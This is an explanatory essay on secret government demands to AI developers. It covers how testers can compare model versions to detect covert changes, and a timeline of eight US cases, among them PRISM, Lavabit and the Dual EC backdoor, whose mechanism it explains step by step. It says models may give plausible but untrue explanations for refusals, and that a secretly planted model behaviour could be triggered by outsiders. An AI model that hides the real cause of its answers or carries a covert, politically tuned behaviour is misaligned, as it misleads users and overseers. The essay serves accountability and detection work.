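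Developers censor themselves in democracies too. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A nervous developer might respond by making its chatbot less critical of the administration. Nobody would have ordered the change, and the company might not even put the reason in writing.

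A government can influence a model through its training data without the developer noticing. Hannah Waight and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, searched a large public collection of training text for phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. They found substantial overlap in about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents. When they trained a small model further on such material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial models gave answers more favourable to the government when questioned in Chinese than in English. This kind of state influence involves no demand that the developer could disclose.

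The models' own explanations, which the Oversight Board considers unreliable, cannot show which of these causes led to a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation was that it would not make protest flyers about any political figure "regardless of country", but its other answers contradicted this. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. This may reflect what the model learned, or it may be a plausible explanation for a refusal that had another cause.

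### Before and after the ministry's letter

Comparing two versions of one model can eliminate some of these causes. Suppose a tester suspects that the ministry in the referendum example contacted a developer in March, and can still use both the February and April versions of its chatbot. The tester writes 40 questions about the referendum and 40 about a similar disputed vote in another country. Each version answers every question ten times. The tester also puts the referendum questions to a rival's models from the same months. These invented figures show how often the answers mention that observers challenged the result:

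| | February version | April version | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| This developer, the referendum | 80% | 30% | −50 |
| This developer, the foreign vote | 78% | 74% | −4 |
| The rival, the referendum | 81% | 77% | −4 |

If the developer had made its chatbot more cautious about elections in general, answers about the foreign vote should have changed too. If new reporting had discredited the observers, the rival's model should also have mentioned them less. The fall was 46 points larger than in either control, a difference far too large to blame on random wording. The tester should still base the margin of error on the 40 questions, not the 400 answers, because the ten answers to each question tend to be similar.

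The tester then asks the February version the same questions again. If its figure has also fallen to 30%, the developer has probably added a filter or a new standing instruction, because the old weights have not changed. If it is still 80%, the change came with the April version, most likely from its training.

The next possible explanation is a published law. If parliament passed one in March that applied to both companies, the rival's steady answers are evidence against this explanation, though the rival may have been slower to comply. By this point the tester has good evidence that in the spring this developer changed how its model treats this vote.

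That evidence fits the ministry's letter, but it also fits other explanations. The developer may have wanted to open an office in the country and decided not to annoy the government. It may have bought a news archive from the state broadcaster. An employee may have believed that the observers were wrong. The tester would need a document or a witness to determine which explanation is right, and could use the dates from the test to write a narrower records request.

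Timing can also mislead testers. A developer may finish training a model weeks before it goes on sale, so a version released in April might contain nothing that the ministry asked for in March. Companies also withdraw old versions, often within a year or two, and a tester who hears about the letter after that has no earlier version to compare with the current one. If the government's influence began before the first release, no earlier public version ever existed.

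Searching for changes without a particular suspicion creates false alarms. Someone who tracks 200 political topics and flags any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time should expect about ten flags at every update, even if no government has interfered. The tester can reduce these false alarms by choosing the topics in advance and repeating any surprising result with new questions.

In May 2025, a pseudonymous developer known as xlr8harder found that DeepSeek's updated R1 criticised the Chinese government less readily than the version released in January. DeepSeek had published the weights of both, so anyone could repeat the test, but the test could not show why the model had changed. China's main rules on generative AI had been in force since 2023, so a new law was not an obvious explanation. However, DeepSeek had become world-famous between the two releases. Officials may have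 begun to pay it closer attention, or its managers may have assumed that they would.

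## How past secret demands on telecom and cloud firms became public

Testing a model can show that its answers have changed, but showing that a government asked for the change usually takes a document or a witness. Telephone, email and security companies have received secret demands for much longer than AI developers have. In eight American cases since 2001, the public eventually learned of the demands, usually because somebody inside a company or an agency talked.

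### AT&T's locked room

In late 2002, technicians at the telephone company AT&T heard about a new installation at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. One of them, Mark Klein, told Democracy Now! that they knew it belonged to the NSA because someone from the agency had come to interview the only employee who would be allowed to work there. Klein transferred to the building in 2003 to run its internet room. He had to connect fibre-optic cables to the new equipment, and he obtained the engineering documents. The cables ran through a splitter, which divided the light into two copies of the same signal. One copy continued to its destination and the other went to Room 641A, which only employees with NSA clearance could enter.

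In January 2006, Klein, by then retired, walked into EFF's offices and offered to prove what the NSA was doing, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026). EFF used his evidence in a lawsuit against AT&T. The public learned nothing from this at first, because the public court copy of Klein's *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2006) contains a title page and a certificate of service but no testimony. People learned about the room that spring, when Klein made a public statement and the press printed his documents.

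An expert witness who had advised the US telecoms regulator on internet technology examined the evidence. He concluded that the equipment was well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data, according to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, and the lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether AT&T had broken the law.

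### The phone records of most Americans

The NSA began collecting American telephone records in bulk in late 2001. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long. At first the companies handed them over under authorisations that the president issued every 30 to 45 days. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how press interest changed this arrangement. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the government was also intercepting international calls and emails. The telephone companies grew nervous, and USA Today reporters were already investigating the records collection. The government therefore obtained a secret court order in May 2006 that compelled the companies to supply new records every day, and the collection continued without a break.

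USA Today reported the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in May 2006, less than five years after it began. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) notes that people had also challenged the programme in court before 2013. But the public had no official document proving the programme existed until 5 June 2013, just over seven years after the USA Today story, when the Guardian published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked.

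The leak made a records request more effective. EFF had already sued the Justice Department for documents about its interpretation of section 215, the law behind the order. In September 2013 a judge ordered the department to release the material it could no longer justify withholding, and the department released hundreds of pages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*.

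### PRISM and Yahoo's secret lawsuit

A day after the Verizon story, newspapers revealed PRISM, an NSA programme that had collected messages from American internet companies since 2007. Yahoo had tried to stay out of the programme by refusing, in 2007, to obey directives to help watch people believed to be abroad. On 21 November that year, the government asked the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel the company to comply. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' constitutional rights, but it lost in April 2008 and again on appeal in August (ODNI, 2014).

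The US government had asked for Yahoo to be fined $250,000 a day, with the fine doubling every week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). The total would have passed $1 billion in the tenth week.

The appeal court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name blacked out. Other companies knew more than the public because the court had let the government show them documents from the case to persuade them to comply (ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*). Yahoo's lawyers had originally heard that they would have to wait 25 years to discuss the case, according to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*.

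Yahoo's role in a surveillance court case stayed secret for about five years. On 14 June 2013, eight days after the PRISM story, Yahoo asked the court to publish its decisions, and the government declassified the company's name within weeks (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*). That September, three months after the leak, Yahoo published its first transparency report (Engadget, *Yahoo issues first transparency report, replete with governmental data requests*, 2013). The remaining court documents took longer, and in September 2014 The Intercept (2014) reported that Yahoo was about to post 1,500 pages.

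### Lavabit's eleven pages of tiny type

The Lavabit case became public fastest because the company's owner, Ladar Levison, shut it down. In the summer of 2013 a court ordered him to provide data showing whom one customer was emailing, and then the encryption keys that protected every customer. Levison printed the keys on 11 pages in type so small that the government complained it could not read them. According to The Next Web (2013), the court fined him $5,000 a day from 6 August until he produced a usable copy. He closed the service on 8 August.

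Levison's closing message told Lavabit's customers that something had happened but not what. Court papers unsealed in early October described the demand, with the targeted customer's name blacked out. People widely assumed the customer was Snowden, and in March 2016 the government accidentally confirmed it by leaving an email address visible in a court file. Levison's lawyer still refused to discuss it because the gag remained in force (Techdirt's *Apparent Redaction Failure Leads To Government Confirming Target Of Lavabit Investigation*). A judge lifted the gag on 13 June 2016, on Levison's fifth attempt (CIO's *Lavabit founder confirms feds' Snowden spy efforts*).

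### The senators' phone records

In 2023 Jack Smith, the special counsel investigating Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, subpoenaed the phone records of several Republican senators. A judge ordered the carriers to keep the subpoenas secret for a year, according to *Blackburn, Cruz, Hawley, Scott Call on DOJ to Release Arctic Frost* (2025), from Sen. Blackburn's office. The senators learned of the subpoenas on 6 October 2025, when the FBI's deputy director briefed them (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Republicans Target Big Three Carriers After FBI Obtains Lawmakers’ Phone Data* (2025)). Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published a one-page FBI document about the records. His committee later counted 84 subpoenas to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, including ten for the records of 20 current or former members of Congress (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley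 Demands Answers from Telecom Companies*).

The end of a gag helps the public only if someone has a reason to speak. Verizon received a subpoena in May 2023 with a gag that would have ended in mid-2024 unless a judge extended it. Verizon could then have told the senators, but they heard nothing for at least another year.

In October 2023 Verizon answered an inquiry from Sen. Grassley about legal demands for Senate phone lines but left out the May subpoena. It later blamed "human error", according to Sen. Hyde-Smith's office. AT&T also received a subpoena. Its general counsel told Grassley that the company had questioned the legal basis for seeking the records of members of Congress, and that Special Counsel Jack Smith's office then dropped the matter (Fox News).

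A change of government helped to reveal the subpoenas, which Smith's lawyers have defended as lawful. By October 2025 the FBI's leaders worked for Trump, whom Smith had prosecuted, and they had a political interest in showing what Smith's investigators had done. An official who makes a secret demand cannot be sure that the next administration will keep it secret.

### When the product itself changed

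Two of the eight cases resemble a training demand, because the company altered a product that its customers were using.

In spring 2015, Yahoo installed software that searched all its customers' incoming mail for a string of characters supplied by American intelligence officials. Yahoo's lawyers and email engineers knew about the software, but its security team found it within weeks and thought hackers had broken in. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned when he learned that the chief executive had approved it. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. When he publicly announced his new job at Facebook, he didn't mention any problem at Yahoo.

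Reuters revealed Yahoo's search of its users' email in October 2016, citing two former employees and a third person (reprinted in Fortune as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail*, 2016). The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted a filter for spam and child pornography to satisfy an order from the surveillance court. The filter looked for a digital "signature" tied to a state-sponsored terrorist organisation (Stanford Law School). Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", but did not address whether it had existed in 2015. Its general counsel then asked the director of national intelligence to confirm and declassify the order so that the company could respond (Fortune, 2016), but officials decided to keep it secret.

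Yahoo was publishing transparency reports by then. For the first half of 2015, it reported that FISA demands for content had affected 21,000 to 21,499 accounts. That was less than half the figure for late 2013, although the company was now searching the mail of hundreds of millions of people. TechCrunch's *Yahoo scanned users’ email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016) raised the question of whether Yahoo had deliberately left the program out of its report.

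Yahoo may not have had to include every account it searched in its reported totals. It counts the accounts that the government specifies, and an order to search everybody's mail for one signature may specify none. The order itself would have added one to a count that was reported in ranges of 500. Narrower ranges would not have exposed the search, because even an exact count would have shown only one more order.

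The other altered product was a random-number generator called Dual EC. Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual EC starts with a secret number, *s*, and two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number. It is easy to calculate *sQ* from *s* and *Q*, but practically impossible to work backwards to *s*. Each round has two steps:

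1. The generator calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and keeps the horizontal coordinate as the secret number for the next round.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. From one output, that person can find *sQ* by trying the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *e* gives *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. That person can then predict every later output of the generator.

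RSA, one of the most influential computer-security companies, made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004, as its statement in Schneier's *NSA Spying* confirms. Other companies built BSAFE into their own products. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that a number like *e* could exist, but nobody outside could tell whether anyone had it. Security researchers urged people not to use Dual EC while government contractors demanded it, according to *The strange connection between the NSA* (2014).

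In September 2013 the press reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had created the flaw in Dual EC. The American standards agency then withdrew its support for the generator, and RSA stopped making it the default only after that (Princeton CITP). In December, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. The company "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed. That denial is compatible with RSA having taken the money in good faith.

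A transparency report would also have missed this, because the NSA had not requested any customer's data or served an order. RSA could have recorded the contract as an ordinary sale. A row in the report for demands about products, like the one suggested earlier for AI models, would have helped only if RSA had recognised a customer's technical preference as a government demand. An auditor would have had a better chance of discovering the arrangement by asking why RSA chose that generator and who paid for the choice.

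The referendum example is similar in that every customer receives the altered chatbot and the ministry could present its request as part of a contract. Testers might notice something odd early on, as the Microsoft researchers did, but still wait years for proof of who requested the change.

### How long it took

| Case | What the government obtained | Began | Public learned | Delay in years | Main channel | Company's own reports |
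|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 641A | A copy of internet traffic | 2003 | Spring 2006 | About 3 | Whistleblower | None published |
| Bulk phone records | Records of most Americans' calls | Late 2001 | June 2013 | About 11.5 | Leak | None published |
| PRISM | Messages from internet companies | 2007 | June 2013 | Almost 6 | Leak | Some companies published reports, without FISA orders |
| Yahoo's court challenge | A ruling that forced Yahoo to assist | November 2007 | June 2013 | About 5.5 | Court unsealing | None until September 2013 |
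| Lavabit | Encryption keys | Summer 2013 | October 2013 | About 0.3 | Court unsealing | A closure notice that gave no details |
| Yahoo's mail search | A search of all incoming mail | Spring 2015 | October 2016 | About 1.5 | Press | Counts that did not reveal the search |
| Dual EC and RSA | A weakness in encryption products | 2004 | Late 2013 | About 9 | Press | None published |
| Senators' phone records | Lists of calls | 2023 | October 2025 | About 2.5 | Congress | At most, subpoenas within a larger total |

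Two cases became public mainly through leaked documents, two through the press, two through court unsealing, one through a whistleblower and one through Congress. No company revealed the demand first, although Levison came close to doing so. The median delay before a demand became public was a little over four years.

Some of these labels are debatable. The table dates the phone-records case from the leak, but using the USA Today story instead would cut the delay to about four and a half years and change the channel to the press. The Dual EC case is labeled as press because a reporter found the contract, but the first evidence against the NSA came from Snowden, whose leak also led to the release of Yahoo's name. Half the cases therefore depended on Snowden, and some might still be secret if he had kept quiet. Six of the eight depended on someone revealing information without permission. The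 exceptions were Lavabit and the senators' records. Even in the senators' case, whistleblowers supplied many of the documents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says secret subpoenas for lawmakers’ call logs undercut congressional protections*.

Both companies in the court-unsealing rows had fought the government. Yahoo lost, but its case produced 1,500 pages of records that a judge could later unseal. Those records would not exist if Yahoo had complied in 2007 without a challenge.

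### The cases nobody can count

The table includes only demands that became public, so its delays make secrecy look shorter than it is. Suppose the government makes 100 secret demands in the same month, and each year a tenth of those still secret become public. After seven years, about 52 would be known, with an average delay of about three years. If the rest kept coming out at the same rate, the average for all 100 would be nine and a half years. A table compiled too early leaves out the longest delays, along with any demands that never become public.

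The known cases probably also overrepresent broad demands, because a technician or engineer is more likely to risk a career over a search of everyone's mail than over a routine subpoena. All eight cases are American, partly because Snowden worked for an American agency, so the table doesn't show that the United States makes more secret demands than other governments. Vodafone reported that officials in some countries had their own permanent link to the network, so there was no individual demand for an employee to leak. The table also leaves out Apple's British notice, which reached the newspapers within weeks and would lower the median time to disclosure.

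The table may also understate how useful openness is, because it leaves out requests that were never made. An official who expects a company to publish a request or fight it in court may decide not to make it. Officials do sometimes give up when a company resists, as they did after AT&T questioned the senators' subpoena, though AT&T raised its question in private. The phone-records case is less encouraging. Press attention made the companies insist on a court order, but they kept supplying the same records.

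### Did the disclosures do harm?

Officials argue that exposure helps the people they are trying to watch. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators in January 2014 that terrorists were already changing how they communicated because of Snowden's leaks. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with programmes that affected individual privacy. The public cannot check the damage because most of the evidence for it is classified.

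The argument is weak for the phone records, because revealing a programme that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found to be of "minimal value" can hardly have done much harm. It is stronger for PRISM, because the same board judged a few months later that surveillance under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, had been valuable, and a target who learns which companies take part can switch to one that doesn't.

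In Yahoo's case, officials said the order was narrow because it sought one signature associated with one group (Fortune (2016)). Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, compared computerised scanning to an email provider's search for viruses and argued that it should not require a warrant (Fortune (2016)). Publishing the signature would have helped the group avoid detection. But Senator Ron Wyden and EFF wanted the court's legal reasoning, which appeared to fall under the 2015 law on releasing significant opinions. The government could have blacked out the signature and published the rest. The oversight board had made a similar point in 2014, when it noted that officials had publicly described some programmes that had not been leaked, without damaging security.

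Keeping a change to a product secret can itself be dangerous. The flaw that Stamos described could have exposed Yahoo's customers to ordinary criminals, and his team could not have fixed a program it did not know about. The Dual EC case was worse. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point *Q* with their own, taking over a weakness of the kind the NSA had promoted. An AI model with a secretly planted behaviour might carry a similar risk if an outsider discovered how to trigger it.

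### Are AI developers more likely to be found out?

AT&T needed a locked room, a splitter and technicians to connect the cables, and one of those technicians exposed the operation. An AI developer may need much less to carry out a secret demand. The ministry's several hundred sample answers would fit in a small file, and two or three people could add them to a monthly update. Finding everyone who asked about the leaked defence document might take one engineer an afternoon with the conversation logs. Fewer people would know about either demand, and they wouldn't have to build anything their colleagues might see.

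The leak about GPT-5.6 showed that employees of AI companies talk, but Sam Altman had told the whole staff about the government's request, and no gag order prevented them from repeating it. In the eight older cases, the people who knew usually faced criminal penalties, a gag or a confidentiality agreement. A classified instruction to three cleared engineers would probably stay secret longer than a memo to thousands of people, whatever the company's culture.

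A secret demand might be harder to hide from a developer's testing staff, who compare each new model with the last one, much as Yahoo's security team watched for intruders. If the chatbot's answers about the referendum changed sharply, a tester who did not know about the ministry's demand might report a fault, and somebody would have to explain the change or tell the tester to ignore it. This depends on the company's tests covering the referendum. A standard set of coding and safety questions would not reveal that the chatbot had stopped mentioning the observers.

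Outsiders also have an advantage over telephone customers, who could not hear a splitter copying their calls. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a referendum and save the answer to compare with later ones. This comparison would not reveal the search of stored conversations in the access example, because such a search leaves the chatbot's answers unchanged. Those users are in much the same position as the senators, who could not tell that anyone had copied their call records.

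A demand that interrupts a service is the easiest to spot. Lavabit's customers knew on the first day that something was wrong, and so did Anthropic's when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. A delay to an unreleased model is much less obvious. None of the eight older cases involved an official asking a company to hold back a product, so they offer little guidance on how long the phone call about the hospital-hacking model would stay secret.
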